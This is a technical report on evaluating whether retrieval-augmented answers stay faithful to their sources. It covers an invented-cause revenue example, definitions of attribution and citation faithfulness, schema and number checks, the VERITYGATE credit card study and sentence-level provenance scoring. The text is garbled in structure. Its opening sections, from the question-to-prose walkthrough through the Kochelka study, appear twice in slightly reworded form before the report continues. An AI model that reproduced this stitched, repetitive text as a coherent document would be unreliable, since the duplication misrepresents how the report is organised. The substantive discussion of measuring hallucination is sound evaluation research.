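# Evaluating whether retrieved answers are faithful to their sources when a language model writes the prose

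## How a retrieved answer is written and what can be invented in it

In retrieval-grounded question answering, software fetches documents or database records for each question, and a language model answers from them instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Most of the literature calls this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Operators can update the documents without retraining the model, and readers may be able to trace an answer to its source. However, *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) notes that a system may retrieve relevant passages and still draw conclusions they do not support, or attach citations that do not support the sentence being cited.

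### From question to prose

An invented example shows the steps.

1. A user asks a question: what was the company's revenue in 2024?
2. A search component compares the question with the stored documents and returns the best matches. Here it returns one record, r7, which gives revenue of $11.8 million for 2023 and $12.4 million for 2024, and nothing else.
3. The system places r7 in the prompt, next to the question and an instruction to answer only from the records. Whatever the model receives at this point is the evidence.
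4. The system produces structured output, meaning fields that other software can read. The fields are answer 12.4 and source r7.
5. The model writes the narration, the prose that the user reads: "Revenue rose 5.1% to $12.4 million in 2024, from $11.8 million in 2023, because of demand in Asia [r7]."

The first four steps went well. The search found the right record, the prompt contained all of it, and both fields are correct. In the narration, the two figures match r7, and the growth rate follows from them, since 12.4 divided by 11.8 is 1.051. But the model invented the cause. Record r7 contains nothing about Asia, demand, or any reason for the rise, yet the citation at the end of the sentence covers the cause along with the figures.

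In some systems a separate program does the fourth step. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) studies a credit card adviser in which an optimisation program picks the cards and a language model explains the choice. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system for rare diseases that ranks candidate diagnoses and then has a model summarise the case for a clinician. The summary cannot alter the ranking, so a score for the ranking does not measure the quality of the summary. In a run over 1,122 patients, software checked whether every gene, disease and symptom identifier in the summary occurred in the system's own record of the case. With one retry allowed, only 24.9% of patients ended up with a model-written summary that passed, and the rest got a fixed template. A single identifier missing from the record fails the whole summary, so the figure is not a rate of false medical statements, but it does show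 that the prose can depart from a result that was already fixed.

### Why the last step adds material

When a model writes an answer in sentences, it can add claims, such as a cause, that wouldn't fit in a form with only a number field and a source identifier field. It writes word by word, drawing on the prompt and on patterns from training. Business prose that reports a rise in revenue very often goes on to give a reason, so the model may give one that isn't in the records. Instructing it to keep to the records makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

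Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of addition in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*. They picked out days with unusually low activity, sleep or mood from college students' phone-sensing data and had three models write a total of 14,922 explanations for those days. A judge model checked each explanation for 16 forms of overreach, such as naming an unsupported cause or putting events in the wrong order. There were almost no timing errors. The models usually described the unusual day correctly and then added stress, fatigue or social withdrawal as the reason. When the models were given a plain prompt, the judge flagged 30% to 39% of items for unsupported causes, depending on the dataset.

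Telling the models to stay within the evidence cut the overall overreach score by roughly 40%, from 0.168 to 0.098 in one dataset. Supplying more evidence did not reliably help. In that dataset, the score under the plain prompt stayed flat as the researchers added phone use, calendars and deadlines, perhaps because the models can also use each new detail to invent a story.

These rates do not apply directly to a revenue answer. The plain prompt asked what may have caused the anomaly, which invites speculation, and the three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) are small. The labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers independently read 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach.

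A model can also replace what the source says with what it remembers from training. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) re-examined a public collection of RAG answers and found one in which the source named a plaintiff as "Joe Doe" and the model wrote "John Doe", the familiar placeholder. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave models deliberately false records. One dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year, despite an instruction to preserve every value.

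Such cases were rare in that study, though. Kochelka and colleagues had nine open-weight models turn short sets of facts into one or a few sentences. The two largest models averaged 4.94 out of 5 for faithfulness on true facts, and the judge found unsupported information in fewer than 1% of their outputs. Across all nine models, swapping true facts for false ones lowered the score by only 0.049 points. So large models add almost nothing when they restate short records. The task and the size of the models both differ from those in the sensing study, and either could explain the contrast. I can't tell which, but I would check the material that joins the facts together, especially causes, before the copied values.

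## How a retrieved answer is written and what can be invented in it

In retrieval-grounded question answering, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents or database records for each question, and a language model answers from them instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Operators can update the documents without retraining the model, and readers may be able to trace an answer to its source. However, *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) notes that a system may retrieve relevant passages and still draw conclusions they do not support, or attach citations that do not back the sentence in question.

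### From question to prose

An invented example shows the steps.

1. A user asks a question: what was the company's revenue in 2024?
2. A search component compares the question with the stored documents and returns the best matches. Here it returns one record, r7, which gives revenue of $11.8 million for 2023 and $12.4 million for 2024, and nothing else.
3. The system places r7 in the prompt, next to the question and an instruction to answer only from the records. Whatever the model receives at this point is the evidence.
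4. The system produces structured output, meaning fields that other software can read. The fields are answer 12.4 and source r7.
5. The model writes the narration, the prose that the user reads: "Revenue rose 5.1% to $12.4 million in 2024, from $11.8 million in 2023, because of demand in Asia [r7]."

The first four steps went well. The search found the right record, the prompt contained all of it, and both fields are correct. Most of the narration is also correct. The two figures match r7, and the growth rate follows from them, since 12.4 divided by 11.8 is 1.051. But the model invented the cause. Nothing in r7 concerns Asia, demand, or any reason for the rise, yet the citation at the end of the sentence applies to the cause as well as the figures.

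In some systems a separate program does the fourth step. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, studies a credit card adviser in which an optimisation program picks the cards and a language model then explains the choice. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system for rare diseases that ranks candidate diagnoses and then has a model summarise the case for a clinician. The summary cannot alter the ranking, so a score for the ranking does not measure the quality of the summary. In a run over 1,122 patients, software checked that every gene, disease and symptom identifier in the summary occurred in the system's own record of the case. The model could retry once. Only 24.9% of patients ended up with a model-written summary that passed, and the rest got a fixed template. This figure shows how often prose can depart from a result the system has already fixed, but it is not a rate of false medical statements,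 because a single unmatched identifier fails the whole summary.

### Why the last step adds material

A model can invent a cause when it writes a sentence, but not when it fills in an answer field that takes only a number or a source field that takes only an identifier. It writes the sentence word by word, drawing on the prompt and on patterns from training, and business prose that reports a rise in revenue very often goes on to give a reason. Instructing the model to keep to the records makes it less likely to add such a reason but doesn't rule it out.

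Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of addition in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*. They had three models explain days of unusually low activity, sleep or mood in college students' phone-sensing data, which produced 14,922 explanations. A judge model checked each one for 16 forms of overreach, such as naming an unsupported cause or putting events in the wrong order. It found almost no timing errors. The models often described the unusual day correctly but then added stress, fatigue or social withdrawal as the reason. With a plain prompt, the judge flagged 30% to 39% of the items on unsupported causes, depending on the dataset.

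Telling the models to stay within the evidence cut the overall overreach score by about 40%, from 0.168 to 0.098 in one dataset. Supplying more evidence did not reliably help. In the same dataset, the score under the plain prompt stayed flat as the researchers added phone use, calendars and deadlines, perhaps because the models can also use each new detail to build a story.

These rates do not carry over directly to a revenue answer. With the plain prompt, the models had to say what may have caused the anomaly, which encourages speculation, and all three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano) are small. The labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers independently read 100 explanations and agreed in 75 cases on whether the explanation contained any overreach.

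A model can also replace details in the source with what it learned in training. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) re-examined a public collection of RAG answers and found one in which the model changed a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to "John Doe", the familiar placeholder. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave models deliberately false records. One record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year, despite being told to preserve every value.

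Such cases were rare among the larger models, though. Kochelka and colleagues had nine open-weight models turn short sets of facts into one or a few sentences. The two largest models averaged 4.94 out of 5 for faithfulness on true facts, and the judge found unsupported information in fewer than 1% of their outputs. Across all nine models, swapping true facts for false ones lowered the score by 0.049 points. The sensing study used smaller models and a harder task, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in results. Still, an evaluator with limited time should probably check the text that connects the facts, especially claims about causes, before the copied values.

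### Four questions under one word

People who ask whether an answer is "faithful" may be asking any of four questions: whether the cited source exists among the records the system holds, whether it supports the claim, whether the model used it in writing the claim, or whether the claim is true. Small changes to the revenue example show that these questions can have different answers.

| Claim and circumstances | Exists | Supports | Used | True |
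|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Revenue was $12.4 million in 2024 [r9]." The system holds no r9. | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Revenue rose because of demand in Asia [r7]." The model took the cause from memory, and it happens to be right. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Revenue doubled in 2024 [r7]." The model garbled the two figures in r7. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Revenue was $12.4 million in 2024 [r7]." The model had the figure from training and would have written it without r7. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
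| "Revenue was $12.4 million in 2024 [r7]." The model copied r7, but r7 contains a bookkeeping error. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first question can be answered with a lookup, and the second by comparing two texts. The last two rows contain the same words as a fully sound answer would, so comparing the answer with r7 cannot reveal either problem.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, make this point about use with a simpler case. A model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that states it. The model may have drawn the answer from the document, or it may have answered from memory and then found a document that supported the answer, which they call post-rationalization. Post-rationalization can also produce a visibly wrong citation, such as when the model cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because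 it contains the word "Berlin". They call a citation faithful when the document is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The statement doesn't have to be true, so a wrong answer can have a correct citation to a document that is itself wrong.

Showing that a source affected the answer takes an experiment on the model, such as changing the source and seeing whether the answer changes. No experiment is needed when a system writes the answer first and searches for sources afterwards, because those sources cannot have shaped the answer. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found that 18% of the approaches using outside evidence work this way.

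Well-sourced statements are more likely to be true. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts checked medical answers statement by statement. Statements citing a relevant retrieved passage were factual 97.1% of the time for GPT-4o and 93.8% for Llama-3.1, and the rates fell when the models cited irrelevant passages or sources they had generated themselves. Both are older models, and a passage can be relevant without supporting the exact statement. Still, a few per cent of statements were wrong even when the model cited a relevant passage.

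### Where the support question comes from

The standard statement of the support question is "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined. Take a self-contained statement *s*, read as of a time *t*. It is attributable to identified sources if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The system provides, along with *s*, a set of parts *P* of some underlying body of sources.
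2. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*."

The time matters because a sentence such as "he died over 15 years ago" means something different depending on the date. When a sentence depends on earlier ones, the full definition has the hearer restate it so that it can be understood alone, and the test applies to the restatement. For example, if a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and the system replies "he was 25 years old", the hearer restates the reply as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A reply too unclear to restate fails the test without being checked against the source.

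The definition allows some reasoning. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of three films running 178, 179 and 201 minutes, from which a reader can work out a total of 558 minutes. By the same rule, "rose 5.1%" is attributable to r7, although that number does not appear in the record. No careful reader would affirm the sentence "According to r7, revenue rose because of demand in Asia." In Rashkin and colleagues' annotation study, one unsupported span was enough to fail the whole output, so the entire revenue narration fails.

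The generic hearer is an idealisation. In practice, Rashkin's team had five raters judge each example, and raters differ in background knowledge and strictness. AIS measures whether *P* supports *s*, not the quality or truth of *P*, which the team assigned to other measures. It requires only that the system provide *P* along with *s*, however the system arrived at *s*, so it does not test whether the system used *P*.

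A yes-or-no test of support also misses differences in how answers use their source. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, gave four commercial systems a report that listed total revenue as $847.2 million and asked them about revenue. One system repeated the bare figure, one quoted it with its context, one rounded it to "over $847 million", and one paraphrased. All four answers pass a simple support test, but the paraphrase treats "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing, an assumption that a reader might want to check.

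### The same words in later papers

Later authors used these terms in different ways. Wallat and colleagues call support "citation correctness", note that earlier papers called it "answer faithfulness", and reserve "citation faithfulness" for support plus influence. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) still uses "faithfulness" for support alone, and cites audits of deployed search products that found fluent answers with unsupported citations. Schreieder and colleagues instead distinguish attribution metrics, which measure whether any source supports the text, from citation metrics, which measure whether the text cites the right sources, usually by comparison with a list that annotators prepared.

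Whether the answer in the revenue example counts as faithful depends on the definition. DeepEval, an evaluation tool, counts an answer as faithful when it does not contradict the evidence. Nothing in r7 contradicts the claim about demand in Asia, so the invented cause would pass. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports an extreme case. Answers written with no evidence scored 0.978 for faithfulness, above the 0.893 to 0.902 of every retrieval method tested, because there was nothing for them to contradict.

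Researchers also disagree on whether omissions make an answer less faithful. Kochelka and colleagues lower the faithfulness score when a text leaves out facts from the record. Many other metrics measure the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, so the bare reply "$12.4 million [r7]" gets a perfect score. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the frontier model with the highest share of supported claims on its benchmark covered only 46% of the relevant facts, and that the ranking of models changed when coverage was counted.

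A faithfulness score means little unless its publisher states the rule used to assign it. In this report, "citation support" means that the cited source backs the claim, and "citation faithfulness" means that the source also influenced the model when it wrote the claim. "Attribution faithfulness" covers both, and "coverage" is a separate quantity.

### Whether a true addition is a fabrication

Suppose demand in Asia really did drive the company's growth. Researchers disagree on whether the narration has then done anything wrong.

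*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the disagreement to a shift in the meaning of "hallucination". Researchers on summarisation used the word for anything the source did not support, whether or not it was true. Later work used it for untrue statements. In the paper's test case, a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address contradicts its source but is correct. The paper's definition requires the evaluator to name a reference and a rule for resolving conflicts, and counts a claim as a hallucination only if it is false according to that reference. Claims the reference cannot settle are "unknown". With r7 as the reference, the Asian cause would most naturally be "unknown", and so would not count as a hallucination.

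*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses "factual fabrication" for statements that nobody can verify against established knowledge, such as a claim about the invention of a "chromoflare device". It puts departures from a retrieved document in a separate category.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) take the opposite view in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, counting any answer the documents don't support as a "grounding violation", even if it is correct. They asked three commercial RAG products 18 questions whose answers were not in the documents, three times each. The products answered 74 times instead of declining, and 45 of those answers were correct. The researchers penalised all 74 because, they argue, the same habit produces confident errors when the model doesn't remember the right answer. They work for one of the three vendors, and 18 questions is a small set. But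 the questions concerned public facts, which a model is most likely to remember correctly, and about four in ten of the answers were still wrong. The error rate is presumably higher for a private record like r7.

This report uses that stricter definition, under which a fabrication is a claim presented as if the evidence supported it when the evidence does not, whether or not the claim is true. A reader who sees "[r7]" will assume that r7 gives the reason for the rise, and will be wrong about that even if the reason is correct. The definition is also practical, because an evaluator can judge support from r7 alone but would need other sources to judge truth. The drawback is that a harmless true remark and a damaging falsehood get the same label, so anyone concerned with harm has to check truth separately.

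An unsupported claim is a fabrication about a record only if it is presented as if it came from that record. "Record r7 gives no reason for the rise; press reports at the time mentioned demand in Asia" may be false, but it does not attribute the explanation to r7, so it is not a fabrication about r7. Hedging does not have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues point out that "may suggest stress" still overreaches when the data contain no evidence of stress. Similarly, "possibly because of demand in Asia [r7]" still cites a record that does not mention Asia.

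## Checking the structured output, and what the check leaves unread

An evaluator can start with the structured output, because a program can check it quickly and get the same result every time. The program needs only the fields, the evidence and some rules. The table lists five checks it can make, with examples based on record r7, which gives revenue of $11.8 million for 2023 and $12.4 million for 2024.

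| Check | What the program compares | A mistake it catches | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid schema | The output with a list of required fields and their types | The source field is missing | The answer field holds 11.8, the figure for the wrong year |
| Existing source | The cited identifier with those of the retrieved records | The model cites r9, which the system does not hold | The model cites a retrieved record about something else |
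| Allowed entity | Each declared name with the names in the evidence | The model declares a subsidiary that r7 does not mention | The prose mentions the subsidiary, but the model does not declare it |
| Exact number | Each declared number with the numbers in the evidence | The model declares 12.9 | The model declares 11.8 and calls it the 2024 figure |
| Required evidence type | The type of record cited with the type the claim needs | A revenue claim cites a staffing record | A revenue claim cites another company's revenue record |

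The number check tests only whether a figure occurs in the evidence, so 11.8 passes whichever year the answer attaches to it. An evaluator who has written down the correct answer in advance can catch a figure attached to the wrong year by comparing the answer field with that reference value. Reference values only help with the fields, though, because nobody can anticipate every sentence a model might add to its explanation.

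### Valid JSON can hold a wrong value

Developers usually ask for structured output in JSON, a text format made of named fields, and describe the fields in a schema. They can also enforce the schema with constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next word or symbol that would break the format. The output then fits the schema, but the software has no information about which values are right.

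*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example of a valid output with a wrong value. A user asks for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model produces a calendar entry with the right person, date, time and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept it. Ray gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 200 such requests, and every output was valid whether or not the software enforced the schema. Enforcing the schema lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%, and in 102 of the 104 entries that were wrong under enforcement, only the duration was wrong.

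On a broader set of small puzzles, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. All three models were very small, though, and one became more accurate under enforcement.

Somewhat larger models don't seem to be harmed in the same way. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a schema left the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B unchanged, since both already produced valid output. Qwen3-8B gained 15.5 percentage points in validity but only 5.5 in accuracy. Enforcement can therefore make the values more accurate, less accurate or neither, and the validity rate doesn't show which has happened. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) repeats Ray's advice to report the rate of valid but wrong outputs separately.

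Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured the gap between valid and correct output for 21 models extracting values from supplied text. On records drawn from Wikipedia paragraphs, GPT-5.4's output matched the schema 99.97% of the time, but every value was right in only 48.6% of records. GLM-4.7 had the highest accuracy on individual values, at 83.0%. In one error, a model extracted a product's target age range from a meeting transcript as 25 to 35 instead of 15 to 35. The field was present and had the correct type, so only a comparison with the transcript could reveal the mistake.

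Some of that gap comes from strict scoring. The benchmark counts "USA" as wrong where the reference has "United States", and penalises correct items listed in a different order. The researchers work for a company whose own model is in the comparison. Newer models may also do better. Still, a model can have a validity rate near 100% and get many values wrong.

### Scoring the revenue answer

The revenue answer has both fields, answer (12.4) and source (r7), and each has the right type. The system retrieved r7, and 12.4 occurs in it. The answer declares no entities, so the entity check has nothing to reject. A question about revenue needs a revenue record, and r7 is one. The answer passes all five checks, and it would also match a reference answer of 12.4.

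The narration still attributes the rise to demand in Asia, which r7 does not mention. The score would be the same if the narration had given a factory fire or a new chief executive as the cause, because none of the five checks takes the narration as input.

A developer could require the model to declare every name and number in its sentence. If the model complies, the entity check correctly rejects "Asia", but the number check also rejects 5.1, because the growth rate can be calculated from r7 but doesn't appear in it. If the model declares only 11.8 and 12.4, the whole sentence passes, so declaring less improves the model's score.

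Some inventions add no new name or number. Suppose r7 also recorded a price cut. In the sentence "revenue rose because the company cut prices", both events would then be in the record, but the word "because" would be invented, and a full list of names and numbers would not include it.

### The credit card experiment

Gupta built and tested a scorer of this kind, VERITYGATE, for the credit card adviser. The optimisation program picks one to three cards and produces typed evidence records, such as which card earns most in a spending category or whether a card's fee pays for itself. A language model typically receives 14 to 22 of these records, plus lists of the names and numbers it may use.

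The model writes its explanation as a list of claims. Each claim is an object with six fields: an identifier, a claim type, the text that the user will read, and three lists in which the model declares the evidence identifiers, entities and numbers it is citing. The claim must then pass four gates:

1. Identifiers: every declared evidence identifier exists in the program's output.
2. Entities: every declared entity is on the list of allowed names.
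3. Numbers: every declared number exactly matches a string on the list of allowed numbers. The integers 0 to 3 always pass.
4. Evidence type: the claim cites the type of record that its claim type requires. A fee justification must cite a fee break-even record, for example, and a comparison must cite a record of which card wins a category.

Let *I*, *E* and *N* be the declared identifiers, entities and numbers, and let *k* be the claim type. A claim passes if

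*I* ⊆ existing identifiers, *E* ⊆ allowed entities, *N* ⊆ allowed numbers, and *I* includes the evidence that *k* requires.

This condition does not involve the claim's text. A claim that declares no identifiers, entities or numbers automatically passes all three gates, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Two of the six claim types, allocation and threshold, have no evidence requirement, so a claim of either type with three empty lists passes whatever its text contains. A model can produce such a claim by accident, because the parser fills in an empty list whenever the model leaves one out.

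The allowed lists also cover the whole case, not just the record a claim cites. A claim about one card could state another card's fee and still pass the number gate, because that fee is on the list.

One of Gupta's simplified examples is the claim "citi-strata-elite wins DINING (delta $691.60 over amex-gold)". The entity gate rejects it because the model's declaration includes amex-gold, which is not on the list. The same sentence would pass if the declaration omitted amex-gold.

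When claims fail, the system can ask the model once for a corrected list, showing it up to ten error messages. It keeps whichever list has fewer failing claims. A filter then drops every claim that still fails and shows the user the rest. The model can respond to an error by correcting the sentence, removing it, or removing only the declaration, and the reported results don't distinguish between these.

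Gupta combined 50 spending profiles with three goals, such as earning cashback, to make 150 cases. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each explained every case under two prompts, one with the full evidence and the other with only a summary of the recommended cards and their value. This produced 900 explanations without repair and another 900 with one repair pass.

### What the rejection rates count

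With the full evidence and no repair, the gates rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims, 59.9% of Llama's and 47.9% of Sonnet's. Gupta warns that these rates don't measure hallucination in the prose.

Before repair, Sonnet's claims produced 985 evidence-type errors, one missing identifier, and no entity or number errors. Without the evidence-type gate, its rejection rate would have been almost zero instead of 47.9%, even though the prose would have been the same.

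The models were also at a disadvantage on this gate because the prompt gave the type of each record but not which type each kind of claim had to cite. A model was given that rule only in the error messages of the repair pass, and even then 841 of Sonnet's claims broke it. Gupta examined 139 evidence-type failures from a smaller run and found that all but one cited existing or declared evidence of the wrong type. For instance, fee justifications often cited the record of which card wins a category. Such a claim may be true and have a good source elsewhere in the evidence.

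GPT-4o-mini made more errors of other kinds, including 388 number errors before repair. That total combines invented or rounded figures with correct figures in a different format.

Gupta also tested whether people agreed with the evidence-type gate. Three raters looked at 25 claims the gate had rejected and the types of record each claim cited, but could not see which type the rule required. A majority agreed with the rejection in 22 cases, or 88%. One rater agreed only 71% of the time and accepted a record of overall totals as support for a comparison between cards, a looser standard that Gupta considers defensible.

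This suggests that the citation mistakes the gate finds are usually real. However, the sample contained only claims the gate had rejected, so the study can't show how often the gate accepts a badly cited claim. The raters also judged the types of record, not whether the records' contents supported the text.

### Where people and the program disagreed

A separate study covered the identifier, entity and number gates. Three raters each examined 25 claims, of which the program had accepted 10 and rejected 15, and judged whether each claim referred only to entities and numbers in the evidence they were shown. Their average pairwise agreement was 74%. Their majority verdict matched the program's on only 50% of the 24 claims with a clear majority, about the rate expected by chance.

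All three raters accepted four claims that the program had rejected. In one, the model correctly assigned $2400.00 of online spending to one card and $6000.00 to another, but it had declared the second value as 6000.0 when the allowed string was 6000.00. The rejections came mainly from such formatting differences, though one of the four claims also cited the wrong type of evidence.

The reverse happened once, when all three raters rejected a claim that the program accepted. They rejected it because its prose mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the list of allowed entities. The model had left the claim's declared fields empty, so the program had nothing to check. This is the same problem as in the revenue example, but in a real model's output.

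The formatting errors are easy to fix because a program can convert both strings to numbers before comparing them. The other error is harder to fix because the program would have to examine the text itself. Gupta leaves both changes to future work.

Gupta attributes most of the gap between the raters and the program to these five claims. But a 50% match on 24 claims means 12 disagreements, so the other seven are not fully explained. One wrongly accepted claim in a sample of 25 shows that undeclared material can pass, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how often.

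### Survival rate and number of verified claims

Gupta reports two main results for each model. The survival rate is the share of claims that pass all four gates, and the volume is the average number of passing claims per explanation.

| Model and prompt | Survival, no repair | Survival, one repair | Volume, no repair | Volume, one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full evidence | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
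| GPT-4o-mini, summary only | 26.1% | 25.6% | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, full evidence | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, summary only | 21.6% | 22.0% | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full evidence | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, summary only | 43.2% | 41.6% | 2.36 | 2.21 |

The survival rate can rise while the user gets fewer verified claims. This happened before repair when GPT-4o-mini was given the summary instead of the full evidence. With less material, it wrote shorter explanations and named fewer things that could fail a gate. An evaluator looking only at survival might conclude that withholding the full evidence improved the answer.

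Repair had a similar effect on Sonnet. Its survival rate rose by 2.2 points, while its volume fell by 0.47 claims per explanation. Llama's volume fell by 0.71 claims per explanation, without a clear gain in survival. Only GPT-4o-mini's survival rate rose much, by 8.3 points, and its small rise in volume could be noise. A second repair pass for Sonnet made no clear difference.

Gupta's explanation is that the stronger models drop claims they can't back up. The selection rule may also contribute, because it keeps the list with fewer failing claims. A list of three claims with one failure is chosen over a list of ten with two, even though the longer list has eight claims that pass. Either way, the evaluator needs both numbers. After repair, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations with full evidence contained no verified claim, so in those cases the filter left the user with nothing to read.

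Another weakness of the survival rates is that their denominator excludes malformed claims, which the parser skipped. Gupta did not keep the data needed to count them.

### A preference test without the evidence

Gupta also asked GPT-4o which of two explanations would be more useful to a reader. One was the filtered explanation, made only of claims that had passed the gates. The other was the unfiltered explanation that the same model had written from the summary. GPT-4o judged each of the 150 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time.

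The judge chose the first explanation, in slot A, in 83% of the 300 calls. Reversing the order changed its verdict in 66% of pairs. It never declared a tie. After averaging over both orders, it still preferred the unfiltered explanations from all three models.

That preference is not evidence about faithfulness, because GPT-4o did not have the evidence records. Its instructions listed faithfulness to the context among the criteria, but the context contained only the user's goal and the names of the chosen cards, so GPT-4o could only have guessed whether a fee was invented. The filtered explanations may also have read badly, since they were the surviving claims joined together.

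Gupta treats the result as an argument for checking by program. The result is a good reason not to measure faithfulness with a preference vote, but it doesn't show how well a judge would do with access to the evidence. Gupta did not run an entailment scorer, which compares a claim's text with its source, on the same explanations. Doing so could have shown how many accepted claims contained unsupported prose.

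The other results also need testing elsewhere, because they come from one application, credit cards, and one random seed for generating the spending profiles. The evidence-type rules are specific to that application, and different rules could produce very different rejection rates.

### Checking the numbers that users see

A program can go a little further by looking for numbers in the text instead of relying on the model to declare them. In *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, Cheng, Han and Sun (2026) used a program to extract the numerical claims from short reports about a user's sleep and compare them with facts calculated from the user's data. In one example, a report put the user's sleep at 1 hour 38 minutes below average, when the correct difference was 1 hour 9 minutes.

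When GPT-5 nano analysed the raw data and wrote the report in a single step, without worked examples, all of its outputs fitted the schema, but 54.2% of its numerical claims were unsupported or inconsistent with the facts. GPT-4o mini also had no schema errors, but its numerical error rate was 20.7%. When ordinary code did the calculations first and the model only wrote them up, the average error rate across six models fell to 0.7%.

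Cheng and colleagues work at Eight Sleep, and the better system was their own. The rates also leave out reports without numbers. But the experiment shows that schema checks can miss errors in the text that a simple number check would find.

Their system also puts suggested causes in a tag field and compares them with what the user has logged. If the user logged only alcohol, a tag for late caffeine counts as an error. A cause field in the revenue answer could work the same way. Since r7 gives no cause, any entry would fail. But the model could still leave the field empty and mention Asia in the prose.

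*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) requires the model to link each number in its answer to a data record, and the program that displays the answer checks the link. Numbers that match get a verification mark. A number without a link still appears, but without the mark. An undeclared number can therefore never count as verified, whereas in VERITYGATE a claim can pass because the model declared nothing.

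The display program can require an exact match, or it can accept rounding, equivalent units such as "K" for thousands, or a stated tolerance with a word such as "about". The looser options let 2400.0 match 2400.00, but they need care. The rounding option rounds both numbers before comparing them. At whole-number precision, 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6, so the check would accept 6.4 in place of 5.7.

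For the revenue answer, this system could verify 11.8 and 12.4. The growth rate of 5.1% would get no mark unless the data source also supplied it. The system would not check the invented cause, because it contains no number. Solatorio warns that users may mistake a mark on a number for approval of the whole answer.

Matching text against the source also works less well outside structured records. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) used RAGTruth, a public set of model-written texts with hallucination labels, to test a checker that looks for exact matches, near matches and simple arithmetic. The checker's F1 score combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of hallucinated texts it found. It was 0.776 on texts written from structured records, but 0.338 on answers to questions and 0.341 on summaries.

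Even the higher figure may overstate how well the checker works. On the structured records, about a third of its warnings were false. On a separate measure of how well it ranked hallucinated texts above clean ones, it scored 0.667, where chance would score 0.5.

### Asking for sentence-level sources with the prose

*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ties the sources more closely to the prose. Its model follows each sentence of its answer with one or more triples. A triple contains a document number, a sentence number and a relation, which can be quotation, compression or inference. Quotation means that the answer largely copies the source sentence, compression means that it condenses the source, and inference means that it draws a conclusion from the source.

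This gives a reader much more information than a document identifier does. Whether the evaluation would catch an invented clause depends on what each score is computed from.

The provenance score compares the model's triples with a reference set that GPT-4o proposed and human annotators checked. All three parts of a triple must match. The program does not check whether the source sentence supports the answer sentence. Suppose the reference contains "Revenue rose to $12.4 million" with a triple that points to the right sentence of r7. If the model adds "because of demand in Asia" and gives the same triple, the triples still match.

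To score answer quality, the program removes the triples and measures how closely the remaining prose resembles a reference answer. The invented cause would lower this score slightly because it is absent from the reference, but so would an extra detail that r7 fully supported. A third score records only whether the triples have the right format. GPT-5 scored 99.85% on format and 17.88 out of 100 on provenance.

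Wei and colleagues also used two language model judges. One has access to the source documents and rates the prose from 0 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Its instructions mention hallucinations, so it could detect the invented cause. The other judge gives the triples an overall score and a score for each relation.

The published average gives the prose little weight. Its values equal the plain mean of five scores, one for the prose and four for the triples. If the judge deducted a full point from the prose for the invented cause, the average would fall by only 0.2. The prose score alone is a better guide to fabrication, although clumsy writing and omissions also lower it.

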